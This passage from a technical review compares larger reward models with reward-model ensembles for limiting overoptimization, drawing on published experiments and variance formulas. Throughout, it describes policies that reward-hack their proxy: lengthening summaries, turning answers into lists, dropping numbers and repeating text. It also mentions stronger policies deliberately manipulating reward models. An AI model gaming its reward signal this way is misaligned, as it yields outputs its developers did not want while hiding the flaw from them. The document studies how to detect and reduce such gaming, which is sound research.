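Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary Qwen2.5 models, without the StackExchange stage, on three public preference datasets. Their results allow a comparison of the effects of size and data in larger models. The table gives the average accuracy on their eight objective tests, after correction for style.

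| Dataset and number of comparisons | 7B | 72B | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 | 67.3% | 69.7% | 2.4 points |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 | 68.1% | 72.2% | 4.1 points |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 | 72.4% | 78.1% | 5.7 points |

A tenfold increase in model size helped more than twice as much with 800,000 comparisons as with 7,000. But the 7B model with the largest dataset matched the 72B model with the middle-sized one. Assuming comparisons of similar length and the same number of passes, the 7B run used about a fifth less fine-tuning compute. The 7B model also needs a tenth of the compute for scoring. On this evidence, a developer who can get eight times as many comparisons should probably do so before switching to a reward model ten times as large.

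The comparison is rough because the datasets differ in more than size. On the four safety tests, the models trained on the largest dataset had the lowest average accuracy at both 7B and 72B. This suggests that more comparisons from the wrong source can make a reward model worse at a particular job. These results all measure test accuracy, which has the weaknesses already described.

Dou and colleagues provide a similar comparison after reinforcement learning. A POLAR model differs from an ordinary reward model in two ways. It reads a reference answer alongside the response that it scores, and before it sees any human rankings, it trains on a large synthetic dataset to recognize whether two responses came from the same language model. The team removed these parts one at a time, using the same human rankings throughout. The InternLM3 policy scored 56.5 before training and reached these averages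 afterwards:

| Reward model | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| With a reference answer | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| With a reference answer and the extra training stage | 62.6 | 63.2 |

The top row is the cleanest test of size in these recent experiments, because both reward models are ordinary and trained on the same data. Nearly quadrupling the parameters raised the policy's gain from 1.1 points to 3.2. Giving the small model a reference answer did almost as well and takes less compute. Reading a second response roughly doubles the number of tokens, while using the larger model roughly quadruples the computation per token. The small model with both additions beat the ordinary 7B model by almost 3 points.

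All four policies also averaged 1.4 to 3.1 points higher with POLAR 1.8B than with the 72B reward model from *WorldPM*. POLAR had a reference answer to work from during training and the 72B model didn't, so this isn't a fair test of size, but it does show that a difference in information can outweigh a fortyfold difference in parameters. Many tasks don't come with a reference answer, so this advantage won't always be available.

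The extra training stages take a lot of compute. The StackExchange data comes to about 30 billion tokens, so training the 72B model on it took roughly 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, about 600 times as much as fine-tuning the 35B model in the earlier example. The extra stages only make sense for a developer who will reuse the resulting model many times or can download one that is already trained.

Fresh data may also help during the policy's training. Gao and colleagues used their formula to work out what happens if a developer stops k − 1 times along the way, collects new comparisons of the current policy's responses, and retrains the reward model. If α and β stay the same in each round and the distances add up, the final gold reward rises by

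β × d × log k

In the invented reinforcement learning example, stopping once on the way to the smaller model's peak would raise the gold reward there from 1.01 to 1.72. The larger reward model, used without a stop, would give 1.30 at the same distance. The gain from stopping is probably overstated, because the formula is unreliable for short distances and each extra round makes the distances shorter. The team did not test the prediction. The new comparisons also need human labels, which cost money even when they take hardly any compute.

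### Does a larger policy need a larger reward model?

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but it didn't seem to find the proxy's errors sooner. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance as the smaller policy's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This suggests that a developer doesn't have to enlarge the reward model just because the policy has grown.

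Developers have used reward models both smaller and larger than the policy. OpenAI kept its InstructGPT reward models at 6B, even for a 175B policy. The Qwen team at Alibaba, which produced *WorldPM*, trained a 32B policy called QwQ against 72B reward models. It used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's score with the average for other responses to the same prompt. This removes the need for a value model, so using a larger reward model doesn't mean using a larger value model too. With one round of updates per batch, a 72B reward model accounts for about 31% of the arithmetic in such a run, and the whole run takes about 39% more arithmetic than with a 7B reward model.

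Wang and colleagues don't report a run with a smaller reward model, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that 39% helped. They compared two 72B reward models, one trained with the StackExchange stage and one without. The policy trained with the first scored 1 to 8 points higher on their internal tests, but this gain again came from data, since both reward models were the same size.

Gao and colleagues tested two GPT-3 models as policies and found that policy size hardly matters. They point out that these policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas may not hold for policies that can. Policies are now far more capable than those of 2022, so a developer who keeps a small reward model because of this result is extrapolating against the advice of Gao and colleagues.

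## How much does a full ensemble help?

A developer can train several copies of a small reward model and combine their scores instead of switching to a larger one. Two teams have tested this at several model sizes. Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization, while a group at Google found that ensembles reduce it but leave some errors uncorrected. Their results allow some comparisons between an ensemble and a larger single model at equal compute, though neither team set out to make them.

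### Gains in the synthetic experiments

At each of their three proxy sizes, Coste and colleagues optimized the 1.4B policy against five reward models together and against each one separately, then compared the ensemble with the average of the five separate results. The separate results varied widely between seeds, which the average doesn't show.

With 44M reward models and best-of-12,500 sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. These percentages depend partly on the gold score's zero point, which the training loss leaves arbitrary. The win rate, which is how often the ensemble's answer to a prompt had a higher gold score than a single model's, doesn't depend on the zero point. The table gives win rates for the variance-penalized ensemble with 25% label noise.

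| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7M | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 44M | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3B | 73.8% | 63.1% |

A 75% higher average score and a 58% win rate can both be true if the single models choose very bad answers to a minority of prompts. The ensemble would then gain a lot on those prompts and little on the rest.

The gain from ensembling doesn't shrink as the reward models grow, and in best-of-n it is largest at 1.3B, where the reward model is nearly as large as the policy. So ensembling doesn't only help very weak reward models.

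### Does the combining rule matter?

In best-of-n with noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when the team selected by the ensemble's mean, but it didn't fall within 12,500 samples when they used the minimum or the variance penalty. The win rates differed little, though. At 44M, the mean beat single models on 57.8% of prompts, the minimum on 58.3% and the variance penalty on 58.2%. At 1.3B, the mean won on 72.3% and the variance penalty on 73.8%. Most of the benefit in best-of-n therefore seems to come from averaging out individual errors, with the penalty for disagreement adding a little.

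In PPO, the rule for combining scores mattered much more. The mean of five 7M models won only 50.8% of prompts. The standard deviation across the single models was 3.4 points, so the mean was hardly better than using one model. The variance penalty won 59.0%. At 1.3B, the mean won 56.2% and the variance penalty won 63.1%.

Disagreement between the reward models during PPO suggests why. The variance between members' scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean score of five 44M-parameter reward models trained on noisy labels, but only about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving toward responses that only some members overrated, and the penalty discouraged this. Low variance alone isn't evidence of quality, though, because the penalty rewards it directly and a policy can also achieve it with responses that all five members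 overrate.

Without a KL penalty, PPO still overoptimized under the conservative rules, though the gold score declined less than with a single model. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented the decline without notably reducing quality, and this held when the team extended a run from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. A single model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent the decline, which reduced quality considerably.

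Ensembles of four members performed noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth member mostly made little difference. Gains should flatten somewhat when the members' errors are correlated, which is the subject of *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026). A fifth member increases the compute of a four-member ensemble by a quarter and may bring almost no improvement.

### Reading the results across sizes

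Coste and colleagues describe the improvement from ensembles as "orthogonal" to the improvement from larger reward models. Their evidence is a bar chart of final gold scores with 25% label noise, grouped by reward model size. At each size, the ensembles outperform the average single model. The team also reproduced Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxies do better.

This shows that a developer can have both gains together. It doesn't show which one to buy first. Suppose that quality is f(N) + g(k) for k members of size N, so that the two gains are perfectly independent. With enough compute for five units of size N, the developer has to compare

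f(5N) − f(N), the gain from one model five times as large

g(5) − g(1), the gain from five members

Both can be positive, as the experiments found, whichever is larger.

The closest match in the chart is between five 7M models, with 35M parameters in all, and one 44M model. The paper doesn't discuss this comparison or give values for the bars, so readers can only compare the heights of two bars in different groups. Its win rates only compare ensembles with single models of the same size. It would be unsafe to name a winner from the chart.

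The compute isn't matched either. One 44M model does about 16 times the arithmetic of one 7M model, so a compute-matched ensemble would have about 16 members rather than five. If gains level off after four or five members at 7M, as they did in the team's tests, the extra eleven would add little. So if five 7M models did worse than one 44M model, a matched ensemble would probably do worse too. If the five did better, they used only about a third of the compute.

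The other pair compares five 44M models with one 1.3B model. The ensemble has only 220M parameters in total and does about 8% of the larger model's arithmetic, so the two are far from matched in either size or compute. A win for the 1.3B model would be unsurprising and would be little evidence about how the two approaches compare at equal budgets.

In the PPO experiments, the policy improved more slowly against the 1.3B reward models, so the team trained it for 6,000 steps at that size and 3,000 at the others. The PPO bars for the largest size therefore reflect both a larger reward model and twice as much policy training.

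### Different fine-tuning seeds or different pretraining seeds

All the members of these ensembles started from the same pretrained model, which earlier work had suggested might be a weakness. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Gleave and Irving trained ensembles of language reward models in 2022 and used the members' disagreement to choose which new comparisons to label. This worked no better than choosing at random, and they suspected that the shared pretrained model was the reason.

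Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested that suspicion in *Helping or Herding?*. They used T5, a family of Google language models, in three sizes: base (220M parameters), large (770M) and XL (3B). At each size they pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds, so each started with different parameters and saw a different sample of text from the same collection. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size.

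They built two kinds of five-member ensemble from these. In one, the members share a pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning seed, as in the work of Coste and colleagues. In the other, every member comes from a different pretraining run. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), answering as a helpful assistant (Helpfulness), and summarizing news articles without contradicting them (XSum/NLI). The labels came from people instead of a gold model.

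The 25 models of each size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. XL models, for example, averaged 71.4% on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models often selected different responses. Given the same 64 summaries, two XL models from the same pretraining run chose the same one 43% of the time, and two from different runs did so 26% of the time.

The team also used other reward models to score the summaries that one reward model ranked highest. With best-of-64, the summaries chosen by an average XL model improved by 2.21 points on its own scores, 1.96 on the scores of models that shared its pretraining, and 1.68 on those of models from other pretraining runs. Scoring with models that shared its pretraining therefore revealed less than half as much of the overestimate as scoring with the others (0.25 points compared with 0.53). The gap between the two groups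 was about as large at XL as at the smaller sizes.

Better diversity led to better results. The team judged the optimized policies with a larger T5 model, T5-XXL, fine-tuned on the same human comparisons. It counted how often the selected response beat a response from the starting policy. With XL reward models and mean scores, the win rates were:

| Task | One XL model | Five, fine-tuning seeds | Five, pretraining seeds |
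|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, best-of-64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, best-of-32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

On TL;DR, varying the pretraining seed more than doubled the ensemble's benefit. The evaluator had been trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so the team repeated the XL tests with PaLM 2, a general language model prompted to pick the better response. Ensembles again did significantly better than single models on both tasks. In best-of-n, the advantage of varying the pretraining seed was significant on TL;DR but not on Helpfulness.

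These best-of-n tests optimize much less than Coste and colleagues did with 12,500 samples, reaching a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats by the usual formula. This may be why the combining rule mattered little and the plain mean was usually at or near the top. On TL;DR at the smallest size, the more cautious rules did slightly better.

In reinforcement learning, the policies moved much further from their starting point, and overoptimization appeared. On Helpfulness with T5-large reward models, when the team halved the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025, the evaluator's average score fell from 1.83 to 1.51 with a single reward model. It rose from 2.09 to 2.20 with an ensemble of fine-tuning seeds and from 2.10 to 2.29 with an ensemble of pretraining seeds. With T5-base reward models, the policy could still exploit an ensemble of five weak members, and the same change lowered the score in every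 case. The score fell from 1.50 to 0.04 with the fine-tuning ensemble and from 1.75 to 1.22 with the pretraining ensemble.

### Five smaller models against one larger model

Eisenstein and colleagues did not compare each ensemble with the next larger single model, but their published numbers make this comparison possible. Five T5-base models have 1.1B parameters in total, 43% more than one T5-large (770M). Five T5-large models have 3.85B, 28% more than one T5-XL (3B).

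The table uses the mean rule throughout. The best-of-n rows give win rates against the starting policy. The reinforcement learning (RL) rows give the evaluator's average score at whichever KL penalty worked best for that option.

| Test | One smaller | Five smaller, fine-tuning seeds | Five smaller, pretraining seeds | One larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base and large** | | | | |
| TL;DR, best-of-64 | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% | **79.2%** |
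| Helpfulness, best-of-32 | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% | **75.9%** |
| TL;DR, RL | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.34 | **1.51** |
| Helpfulness, RL | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.75 | **1.83** |
| **Large and XL** | | | | |
| TL;DR, best-of-64 | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% | **85.3%** |
| Helpfulness, best-of-32 | 75.9% | 77.6% | **79.2%** | 77.9% |
| TL;DR, RL | 1.51 | 1.66 | **2.04** | 1.73 |
| Helpfulness, RL | 1.83 | 2.20 | 2.29 | **2.32** |

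The larger single model beat the ensemble of models fine-tuned with different seeds in all eight tests, despite having fewer parameters. Some of the margins are small, such as 0.3 points for Helpfulness at the upper step, and the tables don't give error bars for them. Others are very large. On TL;DR with reinforcement learning, five T5-base models were barely better than one, while a single T5-large was far better than either. Adding four more base-size models doesn't help in any cases where none of them can tell a good summary from a bad one.

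This result favours the larger model. It is the most relevant one for a developer who can download both sizes of pretrained model, because varying the fine-tuning seed is then the only way to get diversity without much compute.

The ensemble with pretraining seeds comes closer to matching the larger model. It lost all four tests at the lower step, but at the upper step it won two and narrowly lost the other two. This comparison is the relevant one for a developer who has to pretrain everything. On equal amounts of text, pretraining five T5-large models takes about 28% more compute than pretraining one XL, so a single model trained with the ensemble's full compute would be somewhat larger than XL and presumably a little better. If win rates rise linearly with the logarithm of size, a model five times as large as T5-large would score about 86% on TL;DR and 78% on Helpfulness, close to the ensemble's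 85% and 79%.

Moving from base to large raised the best-of-n win rate by 10.7 points on TL;DR and 3.2 on Helpfulness, while moving from large to XL added only 6.1 and 2.0. A pretraining ensemble added 3.6, 5.8 and 4.7 points on TL;DR at base, large and XL, and 2.5, 3.3 and 3.7 on Helpfulness, so its gains did not shrink in the same way. Ensembles may therefore become more competitive as models grow, but the evidence covers only three model sizes, and XL is small by current standards.

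Another reason for caution is that the evaluator is itself a large T5 model trained on the same comparisons, so its scores may resemble a T5-XL's more than a T5-large's. The PaLM 2 check can't settle this, because the team ran it only for XL reward models. The reinforcement learning rows also compare policies trained with the same choice of KL penalties but not at the same KL distance, so one policy may have moved much further than another to reach its score. This could bias the comparison in either direction. On Helpfulness, both kinds of T5-large ensemble did best at the weakest penalty tried and might have improved further with a weaker one.

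Most developers cannot pretrain five models just to make a reward ensemble. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes a way to make best-of-n safer with one reward model, calls ensembles in general impractical because organizations typically train only one reward model per domain. For ensembles that differ only in fine-tuning seed, that objection is partly about habit, since the extra fine-tuning takes modest compute. The extra scoring also takes modest compute in PPO, but substantial compute in best-of-n. The objection to pretraining several models is harder to answer, although Eisenstein and colleagues have released all 15 of their pretrained models.

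### Errors that every member shares

Even the ensembles with pretraining seeds had blind spots. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which policies trained against T5-large reward models had become unlike the human-labeled data, and found five that the ensemble did not prevent:

- On Helpfulness, about half of the answers became lists. Only about 8% of the responses in the comparison data were lists, and people preferred them no more often than they rejected them.
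- On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled.
- On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that claims less has fewer chances to contradict the article.

The last case may also explain why both kinds of ensemble helped only slightly on XSum/NLI. Every reward model there gave high scores to the same simple strategy, so the ensembles had little disagreement to use.

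The team's explanation is that disagreement between ensemble members is most useful near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data. Optimization can move the policy far from that boundary, to responses unlike any in the members' training data. If the members all learned that slightly longer summaries are slightly better, they may all apply that rule to summaries twice as long. The team ran this check at only one reward model size, so it doesn't show whether a T5-XL would have avoided the same mistakes.

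This largely reconciles the two sets of experiments. Coste and colleagues added label noise by flipping a random quarter of the labels. Random flips don't favour long answers, lists or any other feature, so they push the five members in different directions, and an ensemble can average out much of the effect. Human labelers make random mistakes too, but they also have consistent tastes that every member learns. Ensembles probably looked best in Coste and colleagues' experiment because the added errors were random.

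Sample answers from Coste and colleagues show another kind of shared error. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single 44M reward model named the right airport and placed it 10 miles from the city center, then repeatedly said it was a hub for a variety of airlines. The two policies trained with conservative ensembles avoided the repetition but put the airport 43 and 70 miles away, when the true distance from downtown is about 14. The ensembles had corrected an erratic preference for long, repetitive text, but they couldn't correct a false distance if no member had learned the real one. One example is weak evidence, but missing knowledge is a natural reason to use a larger model rather than more copies of a small one.

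### Mixing different models

A developer can also get diversity by downloading backbones that different organizations have pretrained. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, tried this with reward models that judge answers about images as well as text. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B, from Alibaba, and InternVL3 8B, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, on the same seven preference datasets and averaged the two models' scores. They then added a third member, the text-only Qwen3 8B, trained on just the text portion of the data.

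| Reward model | Accuracy on image benchmarks | Accuracy on text benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 81.0% | 74.8% |
| InternVL3 8B | 78.1% | 81.1% |
| Average of the two | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Average with Qwen3 8B added | 82.6% | 82.7% |

Averaging the first two models beat the better one by 1.6 points on images but fell 0.4 points short of the better one on text, although the team reports consistent gains on both kinds of benchmark. The two backbones have different strengths, and a plain average dilutes a strong member with a weaker one. Weighting the members by their validation accuracy gave 81.2% on images and 77.6% on text, both lower than the plain average.

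Adding Qwen3 8B raised the ensemble's text accuracy above that of either original member. This gain may come partly from adding a strong member rather than from averaging, because Qwen3 8B is a text specialist. When the team tested it alone on the text benchmarks, it did better than Qwen2.5-VL 7B trained on the same text data. The team recommends a separate text reward model and a switch that picks a model according to the input. For text, that would take about a third of the scoring compute of the three-member average.

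This experiment did not include a matched larger model. The team did compare Qwen2.5-VL at 7B and 32B, and the larger model scored 0.9 points higher on images and 6.1 higher on text. But it trained those models on a smaller dataset, so their scores can't be compared with the ensemble's. The differences between the two sizes suggest that the choice between an ensemble and a larger model depends on the task. A second backbone might be the better use of compute for images, and more parameters might be better for text.

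These figures are accuracies on fixed pairs of responses, so they don't directly measure overoptimization. A policy trained against the average of two unrelated backbones has to exploit errors in both at once, which should be harder than exploiting errors in two copies of the same one. *BaseReward* also reports training a policy with reinforcement learning, but it used a single reward model because compute was limited.

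## When should several small models beat one large one?

Averaging five reward models reduces only the errors they don't share, while a larger model may make fewer errors of every kind. Which is the better use of the same compute therefore depends on how similar the five models' errors are and how quickly errors decrease as a model grows.

### How many independent models is an ensemble worth?

Suppose J reward models score responses on a common scale, and define a model's error as its score minus the response's true quality. Each model's error has variance σ² across responses, and the errors of any two models have an average correlation of ρ. The mean of the J scores then has an error variance of

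σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Averaging J reward models whose errors each have variance σ² reduces the error variance to σ²/J if the errors are independent (ρ = 0), but leaves it at σ² for any J if they are identical (ρ = 1).

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, by Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab, restates this as an effective ensemble size, the number of independent models whose mean would have the same error variance:

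J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Five models with ρ = 0.8 have an effective size of 5/4.2, or about 1.2. With ρ = 0.3, it is 5/2.2, or about 2.3. Adding models can't raise the effective size above 1/ρ, which is 1.25 in the first case and 3.3 in the second.

The formula may also explain why Coste and colleagues saw little benefit from a fifth member. At ρ = 0.5, the effective size is 1.5 with three members, 1.6 with four and 1.67 with five, so the fifth member adds only 4%.

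### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

Each model's error can be split into a part that all the models share, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging leaves the shared part untouched and divides the variance of the other part by J. Disagreement, the variance between the members' scores for one response, depends only on the second part. Its expected value is

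σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The table gives both quantities for five members with σ² = 1.

| ρ | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

In this case, the ensemble whose members agree more has the less accurate mean, so a developer who took agreement as a sign of reliability would pick the wrong one.

Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that no calculation on the scores alone can detect an error that all the models share. If five models all score long answers 2 points higher than short ones, the long answers may really be 2 points better, or length may make no difference and all five models may overrate it. The scores are the same in both cases. The variance penalty is calculated only from the scores, so it could not stop the lists and overlong summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues observed. Finding a shared error requires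 outside evidence, such as human ratings or a check that an answer is correct.

Researchers often measure errors against a stronger reward model, but any noise in that model's scores is added to every member's measured error, which makes the members' errors look more correlated than they are. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3 and the noise has half the variance of a member's error. The measured correlation would be 0.53, and five members would appear equivalent to 1.6 independent models instead of 2.3. If the stronger model has the same biases as the members, the measured correlation is too low instead, because the measurement misses the error they share.

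Two separate measures of quality can remove the noise if we compute the covariance between the errors measured against one and the errors measured against the other. This requires the measures' errors to be independent of each other and of the members' errors. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the ensemble mean had a true error variance of 0.625. At the highest noise level, a single noisy measure gave an estimate of 1.63, and two measures gave 0.62. Two reward models are unlikely to be independent enough for this, so a reward model and an exact check of the answer would be a better pair.

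### How much can best-of-n exploit?

Afrin and Shihab also bound the harm that errors can do in best-of-n, assuming that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. Apart from any constant offset, which doesn't affect the choice, the selected response's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

√(2v log n)

On average, the selected response is also worse than the best of the n responses by at most twice that amount. For an ensemble's mean score, v is σ²/J_eff.

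The bound grows with the square root of log n, so increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raises it by only 41%. A modest increase in effective size therefore allows much more sampling. An ensemble can search n^J_eff responses before its bound reaches that of one model searching n. If the single model searches 100 responses, five members with ρ = 0.8 can search about 240, and five with ρ = 0.3 can search about 35,000.

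This is an upper bound, and the actual overstatement may be well below it. The bound assumes that the errors stay well behaved as the search continues. Repeated policy training can break that assumption by moving the policy toward responses that the reward models score inaccurately, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for PPO.

### What tests of real reward models found

Afrin and Shihab measured the effective size of ensembles built from five public reward models: three DeBERTa checkpoints, one model based on Gemma 2B and one based on Mistral 7B. They applied best-of-32 selection to responses from two small language models and measured quality with a held-out reward model based on Llama. A four-member ensemble covering all three families had an effective size of only about 1.5.

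Compared with a single DeBERTa model, that ensemble overstated the quality of the selected response by 33% less for one language model and 46% less for the other. The gap in quality between the selected response and the best available one shrank by only 10% and 16%. The ensemble therefore improved the accuracy of the selected response's score more than it improved the selection itself. These comparisons changed which reward models were used as well as how many, so they don't isolate the effect of ensembling.

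The effective size of 1.5 also depends on the held-out model. If that model's scores are noisy, the true figure would be higher than 1.5. In another test, two possible held-out models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics answers and −0.21 on open-ended ones. Because they disagree that much, an error correlation measured against either one is at best a rough estimate.

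A further test avoided this difficulty by using grade-school math problems with known answers. The team tried all 31 combinations of the five reward models on the same 32 answers per problem. On the 120 test problems, the mean of all five selected a correct answer 10% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The best single model, which the team chose on separate data, selected a correct answer 7.5% of the time, but the difference between it and the ensemble was not statistically significant. Taking the minimum, penalizing disagreement or weighting the members by their error covariances did not clearly beat the plain mean.

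Differences were hard to find in this setting because the language model that wrote the answers got only about 3% of them right. The test also did not include a larger single model that used as much compute as the ensemble.

### A break-even condition

The variance formula can be turned into a rough comparison with a larger model. What follows is an original illustration, not a result from the literature. Suppose error variance falls as N^(−a) when the number of parameters N grows. A model J times larger then has an error variance of σ²/J^a, while an ensemble of J smaller ones has σ²/J_eff. The ensemble is better if J_eff is greater than J^a, and the two are equal when

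ρ = (J^(1 − a) − 1) / (J − 1)

The ensemble wins if the members' errors are less correlated than this. For five members:

| a | Error variance of one model five times larger | Break-even ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85σ² | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.62σ² | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.45σ² | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.20σ² | 0 |

If performance improves slowly with model size, several small models can beat one large one even when they are quite similar. At a = 0.3, they do so if their errors are no more than moderately correlated. Afrin and Shihab measured an effective size of 1.5 with four members, which gives a break-even a of about 0.29, though their members came in several sizes and the formula assumes equal ones.

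A developer can also split a budget into a few medium-sized models. With the total number of parameters fixed, the error variance is lowest at

J = (1 − a)(1 − ρ) / (aρ)

If a + ρ is 1 or more, the optimal number of members is at most 1, so a single model is best. With a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the optimum is 2.3 members. Two models then beat one that is twice as large, but one model ten times as large beats ten small ones, because the ensemble's effective size can never exceed 2, while a single model keeps improving as it grows.

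The illustration leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Bias.** The formula uses one exponent for all errors and holds ρ fixed. A larger model may know facts that no smaller one does, which would remove shared errors in particular. An ensemble can't do that at any value of J.
- **Conservative aggregation.** The formula applies to the mean. In the PPO experiments of Coste and colleagues, the variance penalty did much better than the mean, so an ensemble may be worth having even above the break-even correlation.
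- **Limited data.** If there are too few comparisons for a larger model to learn more from them, a is close to zero, and almost any difference between the members favours the ensemble. But if every member is guessing, neither option helps.

Variance also describes the typical size of a reward model's errors, but heavy optimization pushes a policy toward outputs where the errors are extreme. Two reward models with the same error variance could therefore differ a lot in how much their worst errors harm a policy trained on them.

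### Theory that favours one large model

Researchers have studied the same choice in simpler models, where they can prove which option is better. In *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) analysed random-feature regression, in which a model passes its input through fixed random functions, called features, and learns only how to weight their outputs. A ridge penalty discourages large weights. More features make a larger model, so the researchers fixed the total number of features and divided them equally among K models.

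"No Free Lunch from Random Feature Ensembles" proves that when a fixed number of random features is split among K ridge regression models, test error rises with K if the ridge penalty is tuned for each K, so a single model is best. The ensemble's error is the squared bias plus the variance divided by K, where the variance comes from the random choice of features. Averaging K models reduces that variance, but putting all the features into one model reduces it more when the penalty is set to keep the bias constant.

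The increase in error from splitting features among ensemble members depends on the amount of data. In tests on a two-class version of the CIFAR-10 image dataset, error rose only slightly as long as each member had more features than there were training examples. With fewer features, members were too small to use the data, and error rose more quickly.

The team derived how error falls as the total number of features M grows, assuming small members and plenty of data. Their fitted values for CIFAR-10 imply that error falls roughly as M^(−0.10) if all the new features go into larger members, and roughly as M^(−0.05) if the number of members and their size grow at the same rate. Adding members of a fixed size eventually stops helping, because their bias remains.

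In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied random-feature models with more features than training examples and little or no ridge penalty. They proved that, without a penalty, an infinite ensemble makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely large model. With a finite budget, an ensemble and a single large model are nearly equal. The variance from the random features is roughly inversely proportional to model size, so making a model five times larger reduces it about as much as averaging five independent models. This corresponds to the last row of the break-even table (a = 1, ρ = 0) if one counts only the error from the random features.

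The team also trained small neural networks to predict California house prices from 12,000 examples. Ensembles had about the same test error as larger single networks with the same total number of parameters.

In the models they analyze, the variance between ensemble members measures how far a typical member's prediction is from the infinitely large model's. It generally doesn't measure how little data there is near a given input. If the same holds for reward models, a variance penalty lowers the reward for responses that a larger model would score differently. A developer could then get much of the penalty's benefit by using the larger model's score directly.

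### Experiments with neural networks

These proofs assume fixed random features, whereas neural networks learn their features from data. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four image classifiers with a single wider one on CIFAR-10. The two had the same average Brier score, a measure of error, on both ordinary test images (0.084) and a newly collected test set (0.210). They also improved on a single small classifier for largely the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new set.

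The team also tested ensembles on unfamiliar images. Among single networks, accuracy on familiar images closely predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Ensembles followed the same trend, even when they mixed different architectures, so they did better on unfamiliar images only to the extent that they also did better on familiar ones.

The results on image classifiers are a reason to doubt that ensembling gives reward models any special protection, since overoptimization also involves unfamiliar inputs. But the unfamiliar images came from fixed test sets, and nobody had searched for images that the classifiers would get wrong. An image classifier also outputs a probability for each class, so a single network already gives some indication of its uncertainty. A typical reward model outputs only a score, so disagreement within an ensemble may add more information.

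Abe and colleagues chose an ensemble and a single network that performed equally well, without matching their compute, so their result doesn't show which is better at equal compute either. They note that ensembling is simple and reliable, that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward, and that the choice may depend on which performs better within a given compute budget.

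In *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020) matched the total number of parameters and found that several medium-sized networks often beat one large one. They trained two kinds of image classifier, VGG and WideResNet, at many widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each width they tuned weight decay and dropout, two ways of preventing a network from memorizing its training data. They judged the networks by accuracy and by a loss that penalizes misplaced confidence, after correcting each network's overall level of confidence. The best number of networks was usually well above one, even when the total parameter budget was smaller than one standard network (15 million parameters for VGG, 37 million for WideResNet).

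The power laws in the title may explain this. A single network's loss fell toward a floor as the network grew, and the part above the floor shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N for VGG on CIFAR-100. Once a network is close to its floor, enlarging it helps little, while averaging can still remove differences between training runs. The break-even formula has no floor, so it lets a large model keep its advantage at any size. In practice, *a* would get smaller as the model approached its floor, which would favor the ensemble.

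Lobacheva and colleagues also found that the largest networks gained less from ensembling. They suspected that these networks needed more careful regularization, or that wide networks differ less from one another. They cite work by Kondratyuk and colleagues that found a similar advantage for ensembles when computation was matched instead of parameter count, so the advantage isn't only a result of matching parameters.

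The image datasets are small for networks of this size, which is probably part of why ensembles did well. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies the data-limited case for language models. A developer with spare compute but no more data can't count on larger models to keep improving results, so averaging separately trained models is a natural alternative.

### Which case does reward modelling resemble?

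Reward modelling looks like the data-limited case, judging by the number of examples. A developer may have 100,000 comparisons, many of them noisy, to train a model with 7 billion parameters. Under Dern and colleagues' theory, an ensemble and a larger model should perform about equally in this case. Lobacheva and colleagues' experiments suggest that the ensemble could do better.

But those results use models that start from independent random weights. The members of an ordinary reward ensemble start from the same pretrained checkpoint, so they share most of their features and probably most of their errors.

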